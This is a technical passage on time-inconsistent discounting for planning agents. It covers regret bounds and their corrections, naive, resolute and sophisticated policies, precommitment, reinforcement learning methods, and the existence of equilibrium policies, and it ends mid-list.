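Let L_k be the value of π_k minus the value of π_t, by the weights of age k. The proof compares L_k with L_(k+1) in two steps:

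1. Replace the weights d^k with d^(k+1). The policies π_k and π_t choose the same actions up to step k, so they bring the same rewards up to then. After that, their expected rewards differ by at most 1 at any step. The change in weights therefore changes the difference in value by at most Δ(d^k, d^(k+1)).
2. Replace π_k with π_(k+1). They also agree up to step k, and from there π_(k+1) follows the best plan by the new weights. This replacement can't lower the value.

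So L_k is at most L_(k+1) plus the distance between ages k and k+1. L_t is 0 because it compares π_t with itself, so L_1 is at most the sum of these distances. The naive policy's rewards can differ from π_t's only from step t onwards, which adds at most ε.

Lattimore and Hutter's published proof differs only in comparing each π_k with the naive policy instead of with π_t, and this causes an error. The comparison leaves a final difference weighted by d^t, which they bound by ε, but ε limits only the rewards weighted by d^1. This step fails for the agent with a receding horizon of 2. With ε = 0, its effective horizon is step 3 because the age 1 weights stop after step 2. At age 3 it plans to collect 4/5 at step 4, but the naive policy never collects anything, so the final difference is 4/5 instead of 0. Comparing with π_t fixes the error, and the theorem is true as stated.

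The 2011 version of the theorem fails in some environments, even though Lattimore and Hutter add an extra term, Δ(d^1, d^t), to the bound. They define the horizon in this version by the reward left to collect after following age 1's best policy, ignoring all other policies. They omit the proof for lack of space.

Suppose an agent can take 0.8 at step 2 or hold out for 1 at step 10. If it holds out, it can still give up at step 5 and take 0.1. Its weights on these steps are:

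| Age | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 4 | – | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 0 |

At age 1 the best plan is to take 0.8 at step 2, after which no reward remains. The 2011 horizon is therefore step 3, and the bound is 0.02 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.04. But at age 2 the agent waits, because 0.81 is more than 0.80. At age 5 it values only the current reward and takes 0.1, which is worth 0.09 by the age 1 weights, so its regret is 0.71.

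In the later paper, the horizon depends on the reward that any policy could still collect. In this example the horizon is step 11, so the sum includes the large change in weights at age 5.

### Rescaling the weights first

The distances can be misleading because they depend on the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. For any sliding discount whose weights fall from 1 to 0, the distance between successive ages is exactly 1, because it is the sum of the drops in weight from each delay to the next.

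That is true of hyperbolic discounting, of a receding horizon, and of geometric discounting in its textbook form γ^(t − k), although a geometric agent never reverses a plan. With γ = 0.9, the weights at age 1 add up to 10, so a sum of more than ten such distances exceeds anything the agent could earn.

Rescaling a later age's weights changes neither the agent's actions nor its regret. The theorem therefore holds for any positive multipliers, and the best bound is the lowest one they give. The age 1 weights must stay fixed because they measure the loss. For geometric discounting, multiplying the age k weights by γ^(k − 1) turns them into the age 1 weights, which makes all the distances, and therefore the regret, 0.

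Rescaling also improves the bound for inconsistent discounts. For example, suppose a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can receive rewards only at steps 2 and 3. Its weights on these steps are 1/2 and 1/3 at age 1, and 1 and 1/2 at age 2, so the distance between the two sets of weights is 2/3. Halving the age 2 weights gives 1/2 and 1/4, which reduces the distance to 1/12. At age 3 only step 3 remains, so its weight can be rescaled to match the age 1 weight. The agent's regret is therefore at most 1/12.

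When this agent chose between 7/12 at step 2 and 1 at step 3, it gave up a plan worth 8/24 for a reward worth 7/24, so its regret was 1/24. The agent still takes the early reward at age 2 if it is only slightly above 1/2, and its regret approaches 1/12 as that reward falls toward 1/2.

### The cost of looking only a few steps ahead

Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to a program that plans only N steps ahead. The agent has a consistent discount with weights d_1, d_2, d_3, ..., but at age k the program ignores everything from step k + N onwards. The weights used at ages k and k + 1 then differ only at step k + N, which the program first considers at age k + 1, so the distance between them is d_(k+N).

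At age 1 the last step that counts is step N, so with ε = 0 the effective horizon is step N + 1. The bound is

d_(N+1) + d_(N+2) + … + d_(2N)

For a horizon of N, the paper sums from d_N to d_(2N−2), which is slightly off. With weights 0.9^t and a depth of 50, the corrected bound is 0.046 and the printed one is 0.051. The rewards the program can see at age 1 are worth at most 8.95, so the agent loses at most about half a percent of that. Because the total weight is finite, the designer can make the bound as small as desired by choosing a large enough depth.

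The bound is useless when there is no discounting inside the window. For a receding horizon of H, each of the H distances up to the effective horizon is 1, so the bound is H, which is also the most the agent could earn by the age 1 weights. Rescaling lowers the bound to H − 1, but this is obvious without the theorem, because a naive agent starts with the first action of its age 1 plan and so always receives the first reward of that plan.

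No smaller general bound is possible for this discount. Suppose an agent with a horizon of 10 can start a job that gives nine equal, consecutive rewards, beginning immediately. Each reward is 0.99 if the agent starts at step 1, and gets slightly closer to 1 with every step it waits. All nine rewards fit into the window whether the agent starts now or at the next step, so it always prefers to wait. It therefore never starts, and loses at least 8.91 out of a possible 9.

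Geometric weights can prevent this even when the window is very short. Suppose an agent in the delay environment has γ = 0.9 and counts only the current reward and the next one. At each step it compares collecting now with collecting one step later, and waiting is worth more only at the first two steps. It therefore collects 3/4 at step 3, just as it would with an unlimited window.

This agent loses nothing under the full geometric weights. But the theorem measures regret with the truncated weights from age 1, which give step 3 no weight. Under those weights, the agent gives up a reward worth 0.54 at step 2 and gets nothing in return. If the cut-off is there only to limit computation, the full weights measure the loss better.

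The loss under the full weights also has a simple bound. Each step forward brings one more reward into the agent's window. Rewards are never negative, so this can only add to the value the agent expected from its previous plan. Over its whole life, the agent therefore collects at least the value it expected from its first plan, and its loss is at most the total weight of the steps beyond its first window. For γ = 0.9 and a depth of 50, this bound is 0.046 out of a total weight of 9. For γ = 0.99 at the same depth, it is 59.9 out of 99, so it guarantees little.

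This agrees with a known result for Markov decision processes. According to *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a program that looks ahead H steps loses at most on the order of γ^H times the error in its estimate of the rewards beyond those steps. A good estimate of later rewards therefore makes up for a short lookahead.

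### An example that nearly reaches the bound

To show that their bound can't be improved in general, Lattimore and Hutter construct a discount and an environment in which regret almost equals it. They fix a final step t and a small number α. At each age, the agent ignores the current reward and gives every later reward before step t a weight of 1. The exception is age t − 1, when there are no such rewards left and the agent gives step t a weight of α. For t = 4, the vectors are:

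| Age | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | α |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 |

The distances between successive ages are 1, 1 + α and α, which add up to 2 + 2α. For general t, the sum is t − 2 + 2α.

The agent can either wait or start a stream of rewards that lasts until step t − 1. The reward is 1 − α per step if the agent starts the stream at step 2, 1 − α² if it starts at step 3, and so on. At age 1 the agent plans to start at step 2, which is worth (t − 2)(1 − α). But at step 2 it doesn't care about the current reward, and starting at step 3 would give it slightly higher rewards at all the steps it does care about, so it waits. It waits at every later step for the same reason. It ends up with only a reward of α at step t, which it gave no weight at age 1.

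Its regret is therefore (t − 2)(1 − α), against a bound of t − 2 + 2α. With t = 12 and α = 0.01, the regret is 9.90 and the bound is 10.02. The gap is tα, which we can make as small as we like. The 2011 example left a gap of about three times the distance between successive ages.

This example is extreme because the agent loses everything it valued at age 1. It shows that the distances can add up in full, but we learn little from it about agents that are almost consistent. For them, the rounding example is better evidence that the bound is exact, at least for a single change in the weights.

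### Other measures of the loss

Regret is measured with the agent's discount weights at age 1. When the hyperbolic agent takes 7/12 at step 2, it does what it prefers at age 2, but the theorem counts only the loss under the age-1 weights. Lattimore and Hutter note that the theorem extends easily to the weights of any later age, but this doesn't settle which age's weights should be used.

The theorem also covers only the naive policy. Small changes can have larger effects on agents that foresee their own later choices. Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022) show in *Stability of Equilibria in Time-inconsistent Stopping Problems* that when such agents must decide when to stop a process, the best value they can secure may jump after a slight change in the rewards or probabilities. Their result concerns changes in the environment, not in the discount weights.

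Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment maximises regret for a given discount. The job with nine rewards comes arbitrarily close to the maximum for an undiscounted window of 10, but there seems to be no general answer. The closest result is in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014), which addresses a similar question about costs. An agent must reach a goal by moving through a network, and each move has a cost. The agent counts the cost of its next move in full and multiplies all later costs by β < 1, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1.

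"Time-Inconsistent Planning: A Computational Problem in Behavioral Economics" shows that the waste can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose an agent weighs all future costs at half their value (β = 1/2), and finishing a task costs 1 today, with the cost rising by half each day. Finishing tomorrow would cost 1.5, which the agent counts as only 0.75, so it postpones the task. The same comparison leads it to postpone again each day. If it must finish by the tenth day after the start, it finishes then, at a cost of 1.5^10, or about 58 times the original.

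Kleinberg and Oren also prove that any large network with exponential waste must contain a structure like this one, a long chain of points all connected to a common destination. The delay environment has the same structure, since the agent can finish or postpone at every step. But the exponential growth depends on unbounded costs. In Lattimore and Hutter's setting, rewards never exceed 1, so regret can't exceed the sum of the age 1 weights.

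Later work on the cost model lets the degree of impatience change over time, as a discount matrix does. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes a version in which β is drawn at random at each step from a fixed distribution. Depending on that distribution, the worst-case ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost is either exponential or constant.

Moghimi and colleagues compared two agents on 50 Atari video games. One restarted its hyperbolic discount curve at every step, while the other, time-consistent agent kept its weights attached to the steps of the game. After 40 million frames of training, the consistent agent did better in 39 games. Its average improvement was 40% and its median improvement 18%, over three runs per game. It also kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that could see how much time had passed.

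These figures compare performance in the games, not value under the first age's discount weights, so they don't measure regret. The consistent agent also becomes more patient as the game goes on, which alone could improve its play.

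## What resolute, naive and sophisticated agents do

Regret measures what the naive policy loses compared with the plan that was best at age 1. An agent with a time-inconsistent discount function can instead be resolute, keeping to its age 1 plan whatever it later prefers, or sophisticated, predicting its own later choices and planning around them.

### What each policy assumes and needs to know

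Take a history that ends just before step t. The policies differ in the weights the agent applies at that point and in what it expects itself to do afterwards:

| Policy | Weights at age t | Expected later actions | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | d^1 | The rest of the plan that is best by d^1 | d^1 and its own age |
| Naive | d^t | The rest of the plan that is best by d^t | d^t |
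| Sophisticated | d^t | Whatever later ages will in fact do | d^t and all later vectors |

A resolute policy has the highest value under d^1 after every history, including those the agent reaches only by mistake. At age t, a naive policy takes the first action of a plan that is best under d^t. Under a sophisticated policy, the agent at age t can't increase its value under d^t by changing only its current action.

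The resolute agent acts identically to an agent with the consistent discount d^k_t = d^1_t. A resolute hyperbolic agent is therefore equivalent to the age-anchored hyperbolic agent.

A resolute agent also needs to know the time. Skalse and Abate prove that some Markov decision processes have no resolute policy that depends on the state alone, because the agent may reach the same state at different times. For example, the age-anchored hyperbolic agent's choice between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow depended on its age. Naive and sophisticated agents with a sliding discount don't need to know the time, because they restart the discount curve at every step. In a history-based environment, an agent can tell the time from the length of the history.

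Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount is consistent, all three policies have the same value at every age. The naive agent loses no value at any step, because each of its actions begins a plan that is optimal by the shared ranking. The sophisticated agent's later choices follow the same ranking, so it has no conflicting choices to plan around. The agents may still act differently where several actions are equally good.

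The condition on the distant future is needed to exclude environments like the following. Suppose an agent without discounting can collect a single reward of 1 at any step. Waiting one more step is always optimal, so a naive agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects it.

### One example under all three policies

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the policies choose differently. The weights are d^1 = (2, 1, 2) and d^2 = (–, 3, 1), followed by zeros. Some of these numbers are above 1, which the definitions don't allow, but dividing the weights by 3 and the rewards by 4 would leave every choice the same.

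At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and then 3 at step 3. The exchange rate between steps 2 and 3 is 2 at age 1 and 1/3 at age 2, so the discount fails the test for consistency.

The sophisticated agent finds its policy by backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works towards the first:

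1. At step 3 there is nothing to decide. An agent that has held out collects 3.
2. At step 2, taking 3 and stopping is worth 3 × 3 = 9. Holding out is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The agent would take the 3.
3. At step 1, continuing therefore leads to the rewards 1, 3, 0, which are worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Taking 4 immediately is worth 2 × 4 = 8. The agent takes the 4.

The resolute agent continues and holds out, because the rewards 1, 1, 3 are worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 at age 1. The naive agent starts the same plan but takes the 3 at step 2.

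| Policy | Rewards | Value at age 1 | Value at age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |

Lattimore and Hutter's text has a misprint at the second step of the induction. It compares the early reward at age 2 with the late reward at age 1, both worth 9. It should compare the two rewards at age 2, when the early one is worth 9 and the late one is worth 6.

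Judged by the agent's preferences at age 1, the sophisticated agent has a regret of 1, compared with 4 for the naive agent. The last column shows a different ranking at age 2, when the agent values the naive outcome most and the sophisticated outcome is worth nothing to it.

### What binding the later ages is worth

The sophisticated agent would like to continue and then hold out, but it can't rely on itself to hold out at step 2. It would therefore give up some reward to remove the option of taking the 3. The most it would give up, in discounted value, is the value of the resolute policy minus the value of the sophisticated one, here 9 − 8 = 1. At age 1 the agent gives current rewards a weight of 2, so this equals half a unit of reward at step 1.

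Skalse and Abate's gym example has the same structure. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, for a value of 1. The naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, for a value of −1. The sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership, for a value of 0. It would give up as much as 1 in value to guarantee that it exercises.

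Strotz called this strategy precommitment, and began his paper with the lines in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up. He noted that a person can either rule out the later option or arrange a penalty for taking it. In the gym example, the agent at age 2 values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so a fine of slightly more than 1 for going home would make it exercise. If the agent can't cancel the fine at age 2, it will never have to pay it, and so loses nothing by arranging it at age 1.

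A refundable deposit also works. Suppose the agent pays slightly more than 1 when it buys the membership and gets it back only if it exercises. At age 2 the refund makes exercising the better choice. At age 1 the agent gives up about 1 for a refund it values at about 1/2, so the plan's value falls from 1 to about 1/2, which is still better than staying out of the gym.

The naive agent would benefit most from being bound to its plan, but it would give up no reward for this because it already expects to keep to the plan. Binding would raise its value by 2 in the gym example and by 4 in Lattimore and Hutter's. A resolute agent would also give up nothing, since it has no use for binding. So an agent that refuses to give up reward for commitment may be naive, resolute or time-consistent. An agent that accepts must expect its later preferences to differ from its current ones.

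In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this reasoning to people. They take the use of alcohol clinics and savings clubs as evidence of sophistication. As evidence of naivety, they point to people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow. They conclude that most behaviour contains some of both.

If the environment offers a way to bind later choices, a sophisticated agent treats it as one more action and uses backward induction to choose it whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so precommitment needs no separate theory. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing that their preferences will be different in the evening.

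### When foresight makes things worse

So far the sophisticated agent has done better than the naive one, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the order can reverse. In their example, a person has a coupon for one film and can use it on any of the next four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each week the person counts the current week in full and halves the value of all later weeks, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with b = 1/2 and δ = 1.

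The naive person skips the first two films, expecting to see the last one, which they value at 6.5 in any earlier week. But in the third week they value the current film at 8, so they use the coupon.

The sophisticated person reasons backwards:

1. In week 3, the current film is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5, so they would go.
2. In week 2, waiting therefore means seeing the film of week 3, worth 4. The current film is worth 5, so they would go.
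3. In week 1, waiting means seeing the film of week 2, worth 2.5. The current film is worth 3, so they go.

They end up with the worst film, which is worth 3 under the weights of week 1, while the naive person's film is worth 4. The naive outcome is also better under the weights of weeks 2 and 3, because a film already seen has no value under those weights.

The sophisticated person predicts correctly and takes the best available action, but still does worse than the naive person, who predicts wrongly. This happens because the sophisticated person will also be sophisticated in later weeks, while the naive person's mistaken belief in week 2 keeps them from using the coupon then, much as a commitment would. If a sophisticated person in week 1 knew that they would become naive from week 2 onwards, they would wait, because waiting would then lead to the film worth 4.

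A small bias towards the present can cause a large loss. Suppose a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 50 weeks, and the agent can collect it once. At each age the agent multiplies all later rewards by 0.9. Waiting just one week is never worthwhile, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would collect in week 49, so it would also collect in week 48, and so on back to week 1, when it takes 1. The naive agent waits for the final reward of about 107 until week 49, when it collects about 97 instead.

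When costs are immediate, the sophisticated agent does better than the naive one. In a companion example, the same person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The naive person puts it off every week and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it in week 2, because they foresee that they would otherwise leave it until week 4. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, the agent postponed a task until it cost 58 times the original amount. An agent that reasoned backwards from the deadline would instead finish on the first day, at a cost of 1.

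O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems like this, where a person must do something exactly once, the sophisticated person never does it later than the naive one. This helps when the temptation is to delay and often hurts when the temptation is to act too soon. But even when the temptation is to delay, the sophisticated person can act too early. In another of their examples, a student would write a better paper on Saturday or Sunday than on Friday, but the sports broadcast the student would miss gets more attractive each day. Judged on Friday, the best plan is to write the paper on Saturday. The sophisticated student foresees that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday.

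These are the values of all five examples by the first age's weights. For the report, they include only the cost of the missed film:

| Example | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 4 or continuing | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Gym membership | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Film coupon | 6.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Report | −2.5 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| Weekend paper | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

No policy can beat the resolute one in this table, because it maximises the quantity that the table reports. The naive and sophisticated policies can rank in either order. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the game-theoretic approach may greatly reduce regret when a discount is very inconsistent, but in the film example it raises regret from 2.5 to 3.5.

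### Saving: when foresight changes nothing

Naive and sophisticated agents sometimes behave identically even when the discount is time-inconsistent. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, study a person who spreads a fixed amount of wealth over a finite life. The discount weights can be any positive numbers and can change with age, as in a discount matrix. The pleasure from consuming c is c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), and a higher θ means a stronger preference for spreading consumption evenly over time. At θ = 1, the logarithm of c replaces this formula.

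They credit the economist Robert Pollak with proving in 1968 that under logarithmic utility the two agents save the same amount at every age. A life of three periods shows why. Suppose the agent at age 1 has wealth 1, consumes x, and gives the later periods the weights a and b. It knows that at age 2 it will consume some share s of what is left. The value at age 1 is

ln x + a·ln(s(1 − x)) + b·ln((1 − s)(1 − x))

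The logarithm puts the share s in a separate term that doesn't contain x. The rest of the expression, ln x + (a + b)·ln(1 − x), is highest at x = 1/(1 + a + b) for every value of s, so a wrong prediction about s doesn't affect the choice of x.

With a = b = 1/2, the naive and sophisticated agents both consume 1/2 at age 1. If at each age they value every later period half as much as the current one, they then consume 1/3 at age 2 and 1/6 at age 3. A resolute agent would consume 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without a way to bind its later choices, the sophisticated agent gains nothing from foreseeing them in this example.

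Groneck and colleagues prove that the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive agent if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1. The discount weights affect only the size of the gap, so the result holds whether the agent is biased towards the present or the future.

Any departure from the current plan misuses savings, as judged by the current discount weights, so the sophisticated agent knows that its savings will bring less value than the naive agent expects. If θ is low, this makes saving less attractive. If θ is high, the agent cares more about avoiding very low consumption later, so it saves more to compensate.

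The argument holds only if the share of wealth the agent consumes at each later age doesn't depend on how much wealth it has. Groneck and colleagues find that the result fails with risky labour income or limits on borrowing, because the agent can then influence those shares by how much it saves.

### Choices that no single discount vector explains

A planner that maximises one weighted sum ranks reward sequences, so its choice between two sequences can't depend on a third that it rejects. The sophisticated policy's choice can depend on such a sequence, and Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that the policy isn't ordinary maximisation under a different discount.

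In their environment, the agent gets no reward at step 1, then enters one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch repeats the earlier example one step later, with the weights also shifted by one step, so d^2 = (–, 2, 1, 2) and d^3 = (–, –, 3, 1). The branches differ only in the tempting reward at step 3, which is 3 on the left and 1 on the right.

| Choice | Rewards at steps 2 to 4, left | Rewards at steps 2 to 4, right |
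|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Continue, then stop | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Continue and hold out | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |

On the left, the sophisticated agent takes the 4, as before. On the right, stopping at step 3 would be worth 3 and holding out would be worth 6, so the agent predicts that it will hold out. Continuing is therefore worth 9, compared with 8 for stopping, so the agent continues.

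The agent doesn't stop at step 3 in either branch, but changing the reward for stopping there changes whether it chooses the 4 or the longer sequence, even though both are available in each branch. A planner with a fixed vector d would have to value 4, 0, 0 above 1, 1, 3 in the left branch and below it in the right, which is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no expectimax calculation, the standard method of averaging over chance events and maximising over actions, can produce the policy.

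The proof overlooks ties. With the weights (–, 1, 0, 1), both sequences are worth exactly 4, so a planner could make the same choices by breaking the tie differently in each branch. A small change closes the gap. Replace the 4 by 3.9 on the left and by 4.1 on the right. The sophisticated agent still takes the 3.9, which is worth 7.8 against 5, and still passes up the 4.1, which is worth 8.2 against 9. A planner would now need

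3.9·d_2 ≥ d_2 + d_3 + 3·d_4 ≥ 4.1·d_2

This holds only if all three weights are zero, and a planner with those weights doesn't care what happens at these steps.

### The dispute over which policy is rational

Strotz wrote that keeping to a plan that is no longer optimal is "not rational". He saw nothing irrational in an agent's preferences conflicting at different ages, but he held that a rational agent must take the conflict into account. It should bind its later choices if it can. Otherwise it should follow the sophisticated policy, which treats the agent's own future disobedience as a limit on the plans available, much like a limited budget.

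O'Donoghue and Rabin say that Strotz and Pollak carefully set out both the naive and the sophisticated assumption, but that later economists tended to adopt one without defending it. Most chose sophistication, which fits the usual assumption in economics that people predict correctly.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute policy in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In his view, an agent can treat a plan it has adopted as a reason to act, even when it would otherwise prefer something else. Such an agent keeps to good plans without needing physical restraints, fines or deposits.

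Lattimore and Hutter's example supports McClennen. At age 1 the agent values the resolute outcome at 9 and the sophisticated outcome at 8, and at age 2 it values them at 6 and 0. An agent that can't keep to a plan therefore gets an outcome it considers worse at both ages.

Strotz would reply that this comparison comes too late. Once the agent has continued to step 2, it can no longer get the sophisticated outcome. It now chooses between 9 for taking the 3 and 6 for holding out, and those values are the same even if holding out was part of a beneficial plan. The disagreement is about whether the benefit of having a policy can justify an action the policy requires when that action is worse by the agent's current weights.

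The argument from mutual benefit is also weaker in other cases. In the gym example, the resolute agent at age 2 does something it values at −1, whereas it would have had 0 if it had never bought the membership. The resolute policy makes the agent act at age 2 on the preferences it had at age 1. A defender of this policy has to explain why the earlier weights should count for more, and the fact that they came first is a weak reason.

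O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that such comparisons are problematic in principle. Under one standard, an outcome is better only if the person would prefer it at every age. They find this too strict, because an objection at a single age can block a change the person would want at all the others. They prefer a long-run measure that weights all periods equally, as a person might before the first choice arises. By this measure, the film outcomes are worth 13 for the resolute person, 8 for the naive one and 3 for the sophisticated one. The measure suits cases of temptation, where the extra weight on the present looks like an error, but it is less suitable if the agent's priorities really change with age.

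Lattimore and Hutter call it irrational for an agent to act as if it were consistent when it knows that it isn't, which rules out the naive policy for such an agent. They describe the sophisticated policy as arguably rational, but say it isn't always philosophically clear that an agent should play it. There can also be more than one sophisticated policy, and their values can differ. They advise avoiding the problem by giving the agent a time-consistent discount function.

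A designer can usually take that advice, and the dispute then matters much less. A program that applies d^1 at every age uses the same weights throughout, so it has no later preference to override. The choice between the policies still matters only where the changing weights themselves deserve respect, as they may when the agent stands in for a person.

### What reinforcement learning algorithms compute

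Recent algorithms for general discounting mostly compute resolute policies, although their designers seldom use the word. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the discount as the probability S(t) that the task is still running at time t. Updating this probability as time passes keeps the discount consistent, as it does when discounting for the risk of death. The value of a state then also depends on the elapsed time. They train a neural network that takes the state and elapsed time as inputs, and the resulting policy depends on both.

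Moghimi and colleagues do the same in discrete steps. If d_t is the weight at the start on a reward t steps away, the value of action a in state s at time t is

Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + (d_(t+1)/d_t)·max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. In the gym example, d is 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the second step the factor is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4 and the agent goes ahead. At the first step the factor is 1/2, so buying the membership is worth −1 + 2 = 1, the resolute value. A program that restarted the curve would use 1/2 at the second step as well and go home.

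Moghimi and colleagues say that the equation finds the best plan "under the assumption of pre-commitment". They call the result time-consistent, meaning that the policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal at every later step, judged by the original objective. Their agent doesn't need an external device to keep it to the plan, since the program never applies any other weights.

They compared their method on Atari games with one that William Fedus and colleagues introduced in 2019. A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of geometric curves, so the 2019 method learns a value for each of many geometric factors and averages those values, without tracking the time. Schultheis and colleagues argue that a policy of this kind can't represent preferences that change as time passes, and Moghimi and colleagues argue that its objective restarts at every step.

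Restarting makes the method resemble the naive policy, but they differ. As Schultheis and colleagues describe it, the method solves a separate problem for each discount factor and combines the answers, so each factor can assume a different future. Suppose an agent averages the factors 0.9 and 0.5 equally and can take a reward of 0.75 now or wait. If it waits, it can have 1 at the next step or 1.5 two steps after that.

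| Option after waiting | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the next step | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1.5 two steps later | 1.094 | 0.188 | 0.641 |
| Best for each factor | 1.094 | 0.500 | 0.797 |

No single plan that begins with waiting is worth more than 0.70, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all take the 0.75. The averaging method values waiting at 0.797 because it counts the late reward for one factor and the early reward for the other, so an agent using it waits.

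Moghimi and colleagues also learn several geometrically discounted values, but they change the proportions in which they combine them as time passes. With the same two discount factors, the share of the 0.9 value grows, as the patient person's influence does in the society of two people. Each step of the task therefore keeps the weight that the original curve gave it.

The planning programs that approximate AIXI and AIμ are naive when their search window or discount curve restarts at each step, because they don't check whether the next search will produce the same plan.

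None of these methods computes a sophisticated policy. To compute one, an algorithm must work out the agent's choices at later ages before its choices at earlier ones, and an agent with infinitely many steps ahead has no last age to start from.

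## Existence, multiplicity and computation of sophisticated policies

Even an agent with an infinite life has at least one sophisticated policy. It may have several with different values, and computing just the first action of one can be much harder than ordinary planning.

### One player for every time step

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's life as a game with one player for each time step. Player t is the agent at age t. It chooses an action for every history that ends just before step t and controls nothing else. All players receive the same sequence of rewards, but each values it with its own discount vector.

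A policy π is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every age t and every history h that ends just before step t,

V(π, d^t, h) ≥ V(π′, d^t, h)

for every policy π′ that differs from π only in its actions at step t. In other words, no age can gain by changing its own action while all the others keep to the policy. This is the exact definition of a sophisticated policy.

The equilibrium condition also applies to histories that the policy never reaches. In the delay environment, the agent can collect a reward of t/(t + 1) once. Suppose the horizon is 2, and a policy collects 1/2 at step 1 but would never collect later. The agent can't improve on this at age 1, because it would get nothing by waiting. But if it did wait, it would refuse a reward of 2/3 at age 2 for no benefit, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

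### Why an equilibrium always exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that every discount matrix has at least one equilibrium policy in every environment that meets their general assumptions: finitely many actions and observations, and a distant future whose value shrinks to zero. Their proof has four steps:

1. For each n, change the environment so that all rewards after step n are zero. Ages after n then have nothing at stake, and backward induction from step n gives an equilibrium π_n.
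2. The policies π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on may never settle down. But the space of policies is compact, so some subsequence converges to a policy π. This means that, for any step N, all late enough members of the subsequence agree with π on every history up to step N.
3. Suppose some age t could gain an amount x > 0 by departing from π. Choose N so late that, whatever the agent does, all rewards from step N onwards are worth less than x/2 to age t. Then choose a member π_n of the subsequence that agrees with π up to step N, with n at least N.
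4. Replacing π with π_n and removing the rewards after step n affects only rewards from step N onwards. It changes the value of keeping to the policy by less than x/2, and the value of departing from it by less than x/2. Age t would therefore still gain by departing from π_n in the shortened environment. That is impossible, because π_n is an equilibrium there.

The delay environment shows why the proof needs a subsequence. With a horizon of 2 and no rewards after step n, the agent collects at step n if it still can. At step n − 1 it waits for the larger reward at step n. At step n − 2 it collects, because step n lies outside its horizon and it knows that it would wait at step n − 1. So π_n collects at steps n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, which are even when n is even and odd when n is odd. The sequence π_n therefore does not converge, but its even-indexed and odd-indexed subsequences converge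 to two different equilibria.

The theorem extends work in economics. Lattimore and Hutter credit Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) and Steven Goldman (1980) with existence results for Strotz's consumption plans. They consider the closest work to theirs to be a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which relates the equilibria of an infinite game to approximate equilibria of its shortened versions. Lattimore and Hutter's game differs from most because it has both infinitely many players and chance events.

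Existence is easier to prove for an agent with finitely many actions than for a consumer who can choose any amount. Suppose age 1 chooses a number between 0 and 1, then age 2 chooses A or B. Age 1 wants the largest number that still leads to A. Age 2 prefers A if the number is below 1/2 and B if it is above, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. If age 2 would choose A at 1/2, age 1's best choice is 1/2. If age 2 would choose B there, age 1 has no best choice, because for every number below 1/2 there is a larger one that is also below 1/2. Existence can therefore depend on how later ages break ties. With finitely many actions, age 1 always has a best action, however later ages break ties.

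### A horizon of H gives H equilibria

Until the agent collects in the delay environment, its only possible history at each step is the one in which it has always waited. Its actions after collecting make no difference, so a policy is effectively a set of steps at which the agent would collect.

At step k, an agent with a horizon of H counts rewards up to step k + H − 1. If a later age would collect within that window, waiting leads to a larger reward. Otherwise, waiting leads to nothing the agent counts. In an equilibrium, the agent therefore collects at step k exactly when no age from k + 1 to k + H − 1 would collect. For H of at least 2, three facts follow:

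- If the agent would collect at step k, it would not collect at any of the next H − 1 steps.
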